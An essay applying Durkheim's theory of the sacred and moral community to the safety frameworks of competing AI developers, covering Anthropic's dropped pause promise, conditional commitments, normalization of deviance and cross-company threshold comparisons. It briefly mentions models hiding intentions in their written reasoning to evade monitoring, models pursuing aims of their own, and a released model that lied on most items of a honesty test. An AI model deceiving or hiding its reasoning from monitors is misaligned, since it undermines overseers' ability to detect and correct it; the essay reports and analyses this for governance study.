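# Durkheim's theory of religion as moral community, applied to the shared safety norms of competing AI developers

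## Durkheim's definition of religion and why it is applied to AI developers

Émile Durkheim (1858–1917) was a French sociologist who founded modern sociology along with Karl Marx and Max Weber, among others. He came from a family of rabbis in Lorraine and trained as a philosopher. In 1887 he began teaching the first official sociology courses in France, at Bordeaux, and in 1902 he moved to the Sorbonne. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Émile Durkheim (1858—1917)*, his early work focused on the material structure of societies, and after 1895 he turned increasingly to shared ideas, morality and religion. His last major book, *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), draws mostly on published reports about the clans of central Australia. Each clan had a totem, usually an animal or plant, and treated the totem and its carved emblems as sacred. Durkheim concluded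 that the power believers feel in the presence of such things is real and comes from the group.

Near the start of the book, Durkheim defines religion without mentioning gods. His definition requires a moral community, a group of people who feel obliged to keep certain shared rules and are joined by more than common interest. Companies that compete to build powerful AI have a common interest in avoiding disaster and a private interest in getting ahead of one another. If only the common interest joins them, the private interest may well outweigh it. This report applies his theory to them because it concerns ties that go beyond common interest. Hardly any scholarship has done this, so the application is an inference from his text and is open to correction by evidence of what the companies actually do.

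### The parts of the definition

Durkheim defined religion as "a unified system of beliefs and practices relative to sacred ...", meaning things "set apart and forbidden". He wrote that these beliefs and practices unite everyone who adheres to them into "one single moral community called a Church".

The beliefs are the group's shared ideas about what its sacred things are, what powers they have, and how they relate to everything else. Durkheim called such shared ideas collective representations, a term that also covered symbols, language and the categories people think with. The practices, or rites, are rules about how to behave towards the sacred things. Durkheim did not think a religion has to derive from a single principle to be "unified". Catholic Christianity has the Trinity, the Virgin, angels, saints and the souls of the dead, and it is one religion because the observances surrounding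 them form a coherent whole.

Durkheim used "sacred" to mean protected and isolated by prohibitions, not holy, divine or very important. Profane things are the ordinary things that these prohibitions keep away from sacred ones. Even a pebble or a piece of wood can be sacred, because the status comes from how people treat a thing and not from what it is. Durkheim rejected the idea that sacred things are simply those that people rank above themselves. A miser ranks gold above himself, but neighbours who say that he makes a religion of it are speaking in metaphor. Similarly, a developer that calls safety its top priority has ranked it above its other goals, and that ranking can change. To treat a safety rule as sacred would be to stop ranking it against other goals.

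Durkheim left gods out of his definition because he thought that requiring them would exclude too much. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had proposed "belief in spiritual beings" as the minimum for a religion. Durkheim's main counterexample was Buddhism, since a Buddhist may accept that gods exist and still owe them nothing. In Durkheim's reading, the sacred things of Buddhism are the four noble truths, which are propositions about suffering and how to end it, and the practices that derive from them. He also pointed to rules inside religions that do have a god, such as the biblical ban on certain mixed cloth, in which he could see no role for belief in God. The Buddhist case is more useful for AI because it shows a set of propositions filling the place that a god fills elsewhere, which suggests that a safety rule is at least the right sort of thing to be sacred.

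The rest of the definition concerns the adherents. The beliefs of a Church belong to the group, and members feel joined to one another by holding them, unlike people who merely happen to agree. A Church in this sense may include a whole people or part of one, may cross national borders, and may have almost no clergy. In an earlier definition, from 1899, Durkheim had defined religious beliefs as those a group imposes on its members. He explains in a note that he gave up obligation as the criterion because it has endless gradations and in some cases an observer can hardly see it. The same problem arises in studying AI companies, because it is hard to establish how obliged an executive feels, whereas there is often a record of what the company forbids and whether the prohibition held when it became expensive.

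### Religion and magic

Durkheim included the community in his definition to exclude magic. Magic also has beliefs and rites, and it deals with beings surrounded by prohibitions, often the same spirits and saints that the faithful worship. But "There is no Church of magic", as Durkheim put it. A magician's clients come separately, each for a purpose, and may never meet. He compared their relation to the magician with that of a sick man to his doctor. Magicians sometimes form societies, but he thought these were rare and unnecessary for practicing magic, and the clients do not belong to them. He conceded that the boundary between magic and religion is often blurred.

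Durkheim held that a magician has clients rather than a Church. An AI company's customers are much like those clients, and they don't form a moral community, however many there are. Nor do companies that buy chips from one supplier or answer to one regulator, because having dealings in common falls short of Durkheim's definition. Durkheim also insisted that a Church includes the laity as well as the priests. Suppose that the safety researchers at several companies regard certain rules as non-negotiable, while the executives who set the release dates regard them as a burden. On Durkheim's terms, the researchers would be a brotherhood of priests, and the industry would not be a moral community.

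### Content and effect

Scholars distinguish substantive definitions of religion, such as Tylor's, which are based on what people believe in, from functional ones, which are based on what the beliefs and practices do. *The Concept of Religion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes Durkheim's definition as functional: religion is whatever system of practices unites people into a single moral community, whether or not they believe in any unusual reality. Functional definitions are broad, and the same entry mentions writers who have counted capitalism, nationalism, Marxism and the following of celebrities as religions. If uniting people into a moral community were the only criterion, any sufficiently united group of AI developers would qualify.

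Anthony Blasi, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Definition Of Religion*, notes that writers often cite Durkheim's 1912 definition as having both substantive and functional elements. Its wording supports that reading. The beliefs and practices must concern sacred things (the substantive element) and unite people (the functional element). A trade association whose members stick together because they want the same tax break meets only the functional requirement.

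Still, the functional label has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a substantive definition as one that depends on a distinctive kind of reality, such as spirits or a cosmic order. Durkheim's sacred is an unusual sort of content for a definition because it is a way of treating things rather than a kind of reality. An observer can therefore look for it without settling whether anything supernatural exists, and groups with no supernatural beliefs can meet the definition. Reeves gives the example of support groups in *Moral Community*, and suggests treating religious communities as one type of moral community among several to avoid confusion. That usage is better for AI developers because it lets one ask whether they form a moral community in Durkheim's sense without calling AI safety a religion.

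### The circularity objection

If religion is defined as whatever unites people into a moral community, then "religion unites people" is true by definition and tells us nothing new. It would be equally circular to call AI developers' safety norms sacred because the developers cohere, then explain the cohesion by the sacredness. Lukes (2012), in *Is Durkheim's understanding of religion compatible with believing?*, accuses Durkheim of building his conclusions into the definition and then proving them with examples. He quotes the anthropologist W. E. H. Stanner's remark that "in the beginning was the end". Evans-Pritchard, in *Durkheim (1858-1917)*, makes a similar complaint and suspects that Durkheim had his theory ready before he found an illustration in Australia.

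The reply is that an observer can identify the sacred by its prohibitions, listing what the members of a group may not touch, sell or bargain over, without knowing whether the group is united. It is then a separate question whether people who share those prohibitions are more united than people who do not, and the answer could be no. Durkheim's own account of magic supports this, perhaps more than he noticed. Magic has protected beings and rites but forms no Church, so sacredness can exist without union.

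The reply works, but it depends heavily on being able to recognise the sacred, and several anthropologists have doubted that this is possible. Evans-Pritchard thought the division between sacred and profane was false and never found it of any value in his fieldwork. He cites Stanner, who could not make sense of Aboriginal life in those terms, and Bronislaw Malinowski, who doubted that the division was universal and gave the Veddas of Ceylon as an example of a people without it. Durkheim himself calls the opposition absolute, yet he acknowledges that some amulets inspire no exceptional respect and that worshippers sometimes beat a fetish that disappoints them.

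These doubts seriously weaken the claim that every religion divides the whole universe in two, but they matter less for a study of AI developers. Such a study only needs a way to tell whether people who hold a particular rule will give it up for something they want. Their willingness to do so can vary, and it tends to show when they are tempted.

Durkheim's evidence is a weakness that is harder to set aside. He believed that one well-conducted case was enough to establish a law, but his own case was poor. According to Evans-Pritchard, Durkheim relied almost entirely on Baldwin Spencer and Francis Gillen's writings about the Arunta, and Evans-Pritchard could find no evidence that either man spoke the language. Other peoples with equally simple technology had no totems. The claim that shared sacred things hold people together should therefore be applied to the AI industry as a hypothesis, not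 an established finding.

### The developers and their norms

Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. They compete for the same customers, researchers, chips and investors.

A safety norm is a shared expectation, which may be unwritten, about how AI developers should limit the dangers of their models. For example, a developer should test a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it, guard the model against theft, and publish something about the test results. Several companies have also written safety frameworks, which they can usually revise themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.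 A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, commits the company to testing for them, and specifies the safeguards required once a model crosses a threshold.

AI developers with separate safety frameworks may still form one community. Durkheim considered a similar case in private cults, such as a Christian's devotion to a patron saint or the worship that a family or corporation conducts for itself. The Christian picks the saint from the Church's official list and honours the saint by the Church's rules, and Durkheim regarded small cults of this kind as chapels of a larger Church. By analogy, a company's framework might be its local version of something the industry shares. But the documents alone are not enough to rule out that it is a private policy that happens to resemble other companies' policies.

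Competition strains the norms. Two developers might each have a model nearly ready and expect to spend six weeks on safety testing. Each would prefer that both test. But if only one tests, the other has six weeks alone on the market, and some of the customers it wins in that time will stay. Both developers know this, and each knows that the other does. A developer that cares about the danger may therefore still cut its testing short because it expects its rival to do so. Defecting here means gaining an advantage by breaking a norm that others keep. Rival AI chiefs faced the same difficulty when they agreed in September 2026 to slow down.

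Durkheim was interested in what influences people before they calculate their own interests, whereas a contract or a law changes that calculation by attaching a penalty. Datta and Milbrandt (2014), in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life: Discursive Monument, Symbolic Feast*, describe solidarity, one of his central concepts, as an essentially moral force that compels people from within to act in the interests of others even when they would rather not. They also stress that sacred things, as he understood them, exist well outside religious institutions. If the people who run AI companies felt such a force, a developer might keep testing while its rival did not, or might never seriously consider stopping.

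Durkheim himself wanted occupational groups, rather than religion, to supply the rules that markets lacked, with each group uniting a whole industry. He thought that modern economies are held together mainly by mutual dependence. Moral communities also do not always restrain their members, since the conviction that unites them can be that they must win because their rivals cannot be trusted with the prize. Showing that AI developers share something sacred would therefore not show that it makes anyone safer.

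### Four predictions

If frontier developers form a moral community around their safety norms, the four predictions below should match what we observe. They are inferences from Durkheim, who wrote nothing about rival technology companies. Two rest on his definition of religion, and the other two, about assemblies and punishment, rest on his wider theory.

Durkheim's theory predicts that members of a moral community will refuse to trade its rules away, because prohibition is part of the idea of the sacred and anything people can bargain over is profane. A company provides little evidence of this by keeping a rule that is easy to keep, so the more informative cases are those where the rule has become hard to keep, for example when a competitor has released a model and testing would delay the company's response. A rule with a written exception for when competitors drop theirs is a puzzle for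 the theory, because the company has stated in advance when it would give the rule up.

If Durkheim's definition fits AI developers, they should share ideas as well as words. He describes the members of a Church as people who imagine the sacred world in the same way and turn that common idea into identical practices. Two companies that both promise to guard against "catastrophic risk" may have quite different events in mind. A fair test would be to give both the same results from the same model and see whether they agree that it has crossed a line. The available evidence concerns a neighbouring group, the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found an "epistemic community" with close-knit networks, a shared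 jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. These findings partly match Durkheim's description. But a shared jargon does not establish that people share the ideas behind it, and a field of people who worry about AI is not the same population as the companies that build it.

Durkheim thought that faith depends on gatherings because they produce a heightened shared emotion, which he called collective effervescence. Lukes quotes his description of assemblies as the means by which faith is "created and recreated periodically". If Durkheim is right, commitment should fade when members stop assembling. Developers who meet often about safety should hold to their norms more firmly than those who do not, and a norm that survives only as a document on a website should weaken. But committed people are also more likely to attend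 meetings, so a correlation between meeting and commitment would, on its own, be weak evidence that the meetings had any effect.

A breach should also provoke punishment from the wider community, because in Durkheim's account the profane cannot touch the sacred with impunity. Datta and Milbrandt list the sanctions for breaking socially instituted rules, which range from ridicule and derision to formal penalties from the state. In the AI industry, the milder sanctions might include public criticism, resignations, or researchers declining to work for the offender. Condemnation from a rival is harder to interpret, since a company gains by denouncing a competitor whether or not it cares about the rule. Condemnation is stronger evidence that the speaker cares about the rule when it goes against the speaker's own interests, as when employees condemn their own employer or a company criticises a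 breach that it could profitably have copied.

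## How a rule becomes sacred, and whether any AI safety rule has

The prediction that members of a moral community will refuse to trade away its rules depends on Durkheim's account of how things become sacred. He thought an object's own qualities contribute little to its sacredness. Australian clans took lizards, caterpillars and rats as totems, though these animals are unlikely to inspire awe, and treated the carved or painted emblem of the animal as holier than the animal itself.

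### From the group to the prohibition

Durkheim's explanation starts with the feelings a clan produces in its members by supporting them and demanding sacrifices. They feel its power but cannot see where it comes from, and the clan is too complicated to picture as a whole. They therefore attach their feelings to its emblem, a simple thing that stands for it. Durkheim compared this to a soldier's feelings about a flag. A soldier may die to recover a flag, even though losing it would not decide the war, because in his mind it has taken the country's place.

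The emblem now carries the group's authority, which Durkheim defined in terms of respect. People respect a thing when the idea of it makes them act, or stops them from acting, without considering whether the result will be useful or harmful. He thought this was why commands are usually short and leave no room for hesitation.

The group also surrounds the thing with prohibitions, which Durkheim called the negative cult. In central Australia the uninitiated could not touch the churinga, the sacred objects that bore the totem's mark, and women could not look at them. People could not say some names in ordinary speech. They stopped hunting and often stopped eating while a ceremony lasted, because work and food belong to everyday life. Keeping the prohibitions changes a person. A boy who had spent months fasting in silence in the bush returned fit to approach sacred things. Durkheim believed that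 every society needs some self-denial, and that a few people have to carry it to excess to keep the average at a decent level.

Sacredness also spreads by contact. If an ancestor's spirit lived in a tree, a bird that landed on the tree became forbidden too, and nobody could hunt the animals that sheltered near the cave where a clan kept its churinga. Durkheim argued that the force was a feeling people had attached to the object, not a property of the object itself, so it could pass to whatever came near. He thought the prohibitions were so strict because the slightest contact could spread the force, which made keeping well away the only safe course.

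Pearce (2014) objects in *Challenging the Anthropomorphic Master Narrative in The Elementary Forms* that Durkheim came to treat society as a kind of person because he believed people feel obliged only towards a moral being greater than themselves. The objection has some force for AI, because "the industry" is not a being. Anyone who thinks a safety rule carries a group's authority should be able to name the people whose opinion binds the executives. A rule that a company writes for itself and can rewrite is a weak candidate for such authority.

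Durkheim's distinction between magical and religious prohibitions gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI safety rules are sacred. He thought magical prohibitions were only "useful maxims", the ancestors of medical and hygienic advice. Someone who ignores one runs a risk, like a patient who ignores a doctor, but nobody is indignant about it. A religious prohibition binds whatever the consequences, and breaking it is a moral fault. Most AI safety rules resemble hygienic advice. For example, a company should not release a certain model because it might help somebody make a weapon, and that reason would disappear if the model turned out to be unable to help. But a useful rule can also become sacred, like the rule against murder, which most people follow for reasons other than its usefulness.

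### The dignity of the individual

Durkheim gave a modern example in 1898, during the Dreyfus affair. A French court martial had wrongly convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish army officer, of treason. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière defended the army and accused the intellectuals who doubted the verdict of threatening social order with their individualism. Durkheim replied in an article. *Durkheim's 'Individualism and the Intellectuals'* (Lukes, 1969) contains an English translation of it with a commentary.

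Durkheim argued that modern people regard the human person as sacred "in what one might call the ritual sense of the word". An attack on someone's life, liberty or honour horrifies them much as the profanation of an idol horrifies a believer. He contrasted this with a morality based on utility, which can suspend one man's liberty whenever the interest of the majority requires it. If the rights of the person stand above the state, no reason of state can excuse violating them. He also warned that a religion that tolerates sacrilege "abdicates any sway over men's minds", because each unpunished outrage weakens the feeling it offends.

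The example suggests that a principle can become sacred even in a modern society. But Durkheim was campaigning for Dreyfus when he wrote, and many of his countrymen were evidently willing to leave an innocent man in prison for the sake of the army. So he was partly trying to strengthen a sacred value as well as describing one. *The Paradoxical Relevance of Durkheim to Our Time* (Jacobs, 2020) quotes his view from 1893 that the worship of human dignity is a common faith, but cannot do all that the older faiths did.

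### Refusal to trade

Psychologists have found a way to measure this idea. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values or trading it for them. The paper calls exchanging a sacred value for money or convenience a taboo trade-off.

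In the first experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, 127 students from campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The libertarians hardly minded either kind, which fits Durkheim's view that sacredness comes from a community and not from the thing itself. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had just read about taboo trade-offs. The researchers call this moral cleansing.

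The second experiment had 228 participants, who read about a hospital director called Robert. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or on the hospital's other needs. Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and chose the hospital, and lowest, at 1.51, when he quickly chose Johnny. When he chose Johnny after long thought, outrage was 3.43, so people faulted him for weighing the choice even when he saved the boy. In another version, Robert had one liver and two dying boys. People then judged him more favourably if he thought for a long time, and it made little difference which boy he saved. Tetlock and colleagues call this kind of choice, between two sacred values, a tragic trade-off.

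Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on an issue such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right of return. Absolutists, who ruled out any trade however great the benefit to their people, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees.

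Each participant was randomly assigned one of three hypothetical peace deals. In the first, the participant's side gave up something on the contested issue. The second added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third instead added a symbolic concession, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred but the participant gained nothing material. The money softened opposition among people who merely had a strong preference, but it increased both anger and support for violent resistance among absolutists. The symbolic concession reduced both among absolutists, and among absolutist settlers it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters.

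The study measured attitudes to imaginary deals, and nobody in it had to turn down real money. Tetlock and colleagues caution more generally that people do not necessarily choose in line with the values their community declares sacred. Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) adds that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it once somebody has redescribed it as routine or tragic. Some evidence from brain scans suggests that people reason less about costs when a sacred value is involved, but the research review *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that the studies with the highest stakes recruited ideological extremists. AI executives are a different population, and the best available evidence about them is what they did when a rule became expensive.

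### Weights and written reasoning

The rule that developers should protect their model weights resembles a sacred rule, but practical and commercial motives can explain it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Security rules about weights extend to the machines and people that come near them, which resembles Durkheim's contagion, but they do so because a thief could get in through any of those. The weights are also among a company's most valuable property, and it would guard them even if it had no interest in safety. DeepSeek and some other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, so the industry as a whole doesn't share the rule.

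Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it should not. Some researchers want a more unusual rule, that developers never penalise a model in training for what it writes there, because the model may learn to hide its intentions while behaving no better.

This is a good reason for the rule, and the sort a doctor gives. It is based on the harm that breaking the rule would cause, so the prohibition belongs with Durkheim's useful maxims. The rule is no worse for that. If a developer applied such a penalty by accident and its staff regarded the accident as a desecration, they might be slower to publish what had happened, and other developers would lose the chance to learn from it. Even a full account of an accident would not show whether the company would keep the rule if breaking it made a model much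 more profitable, since nobody would have chosen to break it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The rule that came closest to being sacred was a promise not to cross a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The best-known version was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original 2023 policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Most readers understood this promise to apply regardless of what competitors were doing.

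On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describing it as an improvement based on more than two years' experience. The company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and regular risk reports with provision for outside review. An appendix is titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

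Anthropic explained the change in the new text, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

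Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the revision, gave a further reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have stopped the company's work while its rivals continued. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, an absolute rule about pausing endangered the honest measurement it depended on.

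In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", like Ulysses.

Some critics thought Anthropic had made a firm commitment, not just given the impression of one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises, and he lists a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among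 those it abandoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote in a remark that appears in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's piece that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. In November 2026 the organisers of a public statement against Anthropic also cited the February decision.

If Karnofsky is right about the earlier wording, the promise was never sacred in Durkheim's sense, because Anthropic had said in advance what might lead it to give the promise up. The employees who urged outsiders to hold the company to it may well have felt otherwise. The rule may therefore have been close to sacred for some people around it but a revisable policy for those with the power to change it. It also didn't last until it was most needed. In the audio version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky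 discusses the objection that the company could have waited until the last possible moment, in case its more ambitious safeguards worked out.

Tetlock's research helps explain why the company's argument persuaded some people and angered others. Critics saw Anthropic making a taboo trade-off by weighing safety against its market position. Anthropic described a tragic trade-off, in which pausing and continuing both endanger the public. That description could be sincere, and it could also be correct. But this kind of redescription also makes people accept trade-offs they would otherwise refuse, and Anthropic stood to gain from their acceptance. The description would be easier to believe if Anthropic used the same reasoning in a case where it led to a commercial loss.

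### Rules that depend on rivals

If a developer promises to pause at a threshold provided that its main rivals do the same, it has to check what they are doing before deciding whether to comply. The sacred is supposed to make people act without that sort of calculation, so on the face of it no conditional rule can be sacred.

A sacred rule can have exceptions. Among some Australian peoples, old men could eat the totemic animal, which was forbidden to everyone else, yet the prohibition remained just as sacred. Durkheim's explanation was that the old men had acquired enough religious dignity themselves, so the exception followed from the same ideas as the rule. An exception that lets an AI company drop a safety rule when rivals defect is different because it applies when keeping the rule would make the company lose its place in the market. The company is then weighing the rule against commercial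 loss, even if only a large loss would outweigh it.

There is nevertheless a strong case that conditional rules are more responsible. If a careful developer stops alone and a careless one takes the lead, the public may be worse off, and a promise that ignores this keeps the company's conscience clear while putting other people at risk. A conditional promise is also easier to believe, because the company can keep it without ruining itself. It gives rivals a reason to show restraint, whereas under an unconditional promise they benefit from the company's pause whatever they do. Even Gallagher, who is very critical of Anthropic, thinks the old policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone".

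The condition is a problem because somebody has to decide whether it holds. A developer that wants to continue has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are not being careful enough, and it usually cannot see inside their laboratories. If all the developers make their restraint conditional on the others', they can all keep their promises without any of them ever pausing. Karnofsky's list of objections includes the worry that Anthropic was signalling it would be the first to defect.

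The conditional rule seems the better policy where developers can check one another's conduct, and close to worthless where they cannot. Durkheim's theory does little to support the rule in either case, because the theory concerns restraint that comes before calculation. A better candidate for sacred status might be the duty to report honestly whether a model has crossed a threshold. A rival's recklessness may give a developer reason to keep building, but not to misstate its own test results. Developers could treat honest reporting as an absolute duty while keeping the decision to pause conditional, and this would also protect the measurements that Karnofsky was worried about.

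Some people at AI companies may regard being at the frontier as a mission and not just a business. If so, the experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest that paying them to slow down could offend them, while a rival's willingness to give up something equally important might make slowing down acceptable. This is a guess, because the experiments concerned a very different conflict.

### How exceptions wear a rule away

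Anthropic changed its rule on a known date and published an explanation. Rules can also weaken without anyone deciding to change them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies her idea to AI companies.

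Engineers had seen for years that the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters were eroding, but the people in charge took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped repeatedly, and the burden of proof gradually reversed, until those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. On the night before the Challenger disaster, engineers argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers who sincerely believed that the launch was safe overruled them.

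Durkheim also thought that tolerated breaches weaken a rule, but he meant breaches that people recognise. A sacrilege occurs, nobody punishes it, and the feeling it offended fades. In Vaughan's account, people stop seeing a breach. We cannot detect this by looking for refusals to trade, because the people involved do not think they are trading anything.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes of the process in AI development. Competition creates pressure to treat safety work as an obstacle. Releases that go well make the next release seem safer than it is. Warnings from safety teams may never reach the people who decide. Finally, the companies largely check themselves. The historical cases are all disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Their evidence about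 AI companies is mostly public, such as the complaints of safety researchers who resigned, so it reveals less about daily decisions than the Challenger records did.

Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes several episodes that could be early steps of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. The same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and at first pointed to safety evaluations of an older model, but later said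 it had carried out additional ones.

In the clearest episode, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. There was an argument for each of these exceptions, and one incident per company does not establish a drift. But in every case the company that wanted the exception also decided whether it was justified. The clan's rules already exempted the old men who ate the totemic animal, whereas xAI announced its exemption when it had a model that needed one.

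## Shared ideas about risk among AI developers

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it continued to classify its models by their dangerous capabilities, as its rivals do. Companies can share the idea of a threshold even if they disagree about what a developer must do on reaching one. Durkheim called shared ideas of this kind collective representations and argued that they play a large part in holding groups together.

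### How a group makes its categories

Durkheim traced even very general ideas to social life. He argued that a calendar follows the rhythm of a people's feasts and ceremonies. Some Australian tribes camped in a circle, pictured space as a circle, and divided it the same way as the camp. A tribe near Port Mackay in Queensland had two halves, and its members assigned everything in nature, including the sun and the moon, to one or the other.

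Durkheim thought categories such as time, number and cause feel binding for much the same reason that moral rules do. People who disagreed about them could hardly act together, so a society allows its members little freedom to differ. Children learn the categories with their language. An adult who tries to think without them meets resistance from other people and from his own mind, and he cannot change them by himself, so they tend to be stable. He also thought that people do not accept an idea merely because it is true, and that scientific concepts have authority partly because the public has faith in science.

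Critics have objected that people could not have divided themselves into halves without already being able to tell one group from another, so the division cannot explain where the ability to classify came from. This is a serious problem for Durkheim's theory of knowledge. It does not affect his more modest claim that a group's particular categories reflect how it lives and that its members feel obliged to use them, and a study of AI companies needs only that claim.

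In Durkheim's account, a clan's totem helps to create the unity it stands for. Australian clans had no firm chief or fixed territory, and because people had to marry outside the clan, a single household contained members of more than one. Clan members shared little besides their name and emblem. Durkheim believed that people know one another's feelings only through outward signs, and that they come to feel as one by saying the same word or making the same gesture about the same object. The AI industry is also scattered and has no central leader, so a shared word or scale might help to unify it in a similar way.

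### The industry's vocabulary

"Frontier" is the nearest thing the developers have to a clan name. It originally described the most capable models, and people now also apply it to the companies that build them, their safety policies and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike a clan member, who could not lose his totem by falling behind, a company stops being a frontier developer if its rivals get far enough ahead. The word identifies the group by its position in a race, so although it could well unite people, it would perhaps do so more in pursuing capability than in restraint.

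"Catastrophic risk" is the usual name for what the companies say they want to prevent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York laws both define it as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

The companies also share the idea of a capability threshold, and most of the leading ones arrange their thresholds on a scale. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" capabilities, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and Microsoft uses four grades from low to critical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had published a policy that used it.

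### How far the texts agree

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Only three of them already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By the time of the 2025 version, twelve companies had published such policies.

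METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements. All twelve include measures to prevent misuse of a released model, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Eleven commit the company to protecting the model's weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities when testing it, and thresholds are of little use without such testing. Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The policies agree considerably, but conditions for halting release or development are less common than provisions for updating the policy.

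The policies also differ on which dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons. The exception, from the Canadian company Cohere, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory decisions. Google DeepMind's policy also covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue their own aims, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

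Chinese developers made a parallel set of promises in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed them, and that some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text. Both sets of signatories promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about their limitations. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if it reaches them, whereas the Chinese ones cover data security and open-source models more fully. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the Chinese commitments, which gave them official weight. Singer thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired them and hoped that more Chinese companies would publish frameworks.

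Two companies can describe a risk in similar words and still draw different conclusions from the same test results. Anterola and colleagues compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written about cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model is likely to add. The two companies have roughly the same harm in mind, but a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

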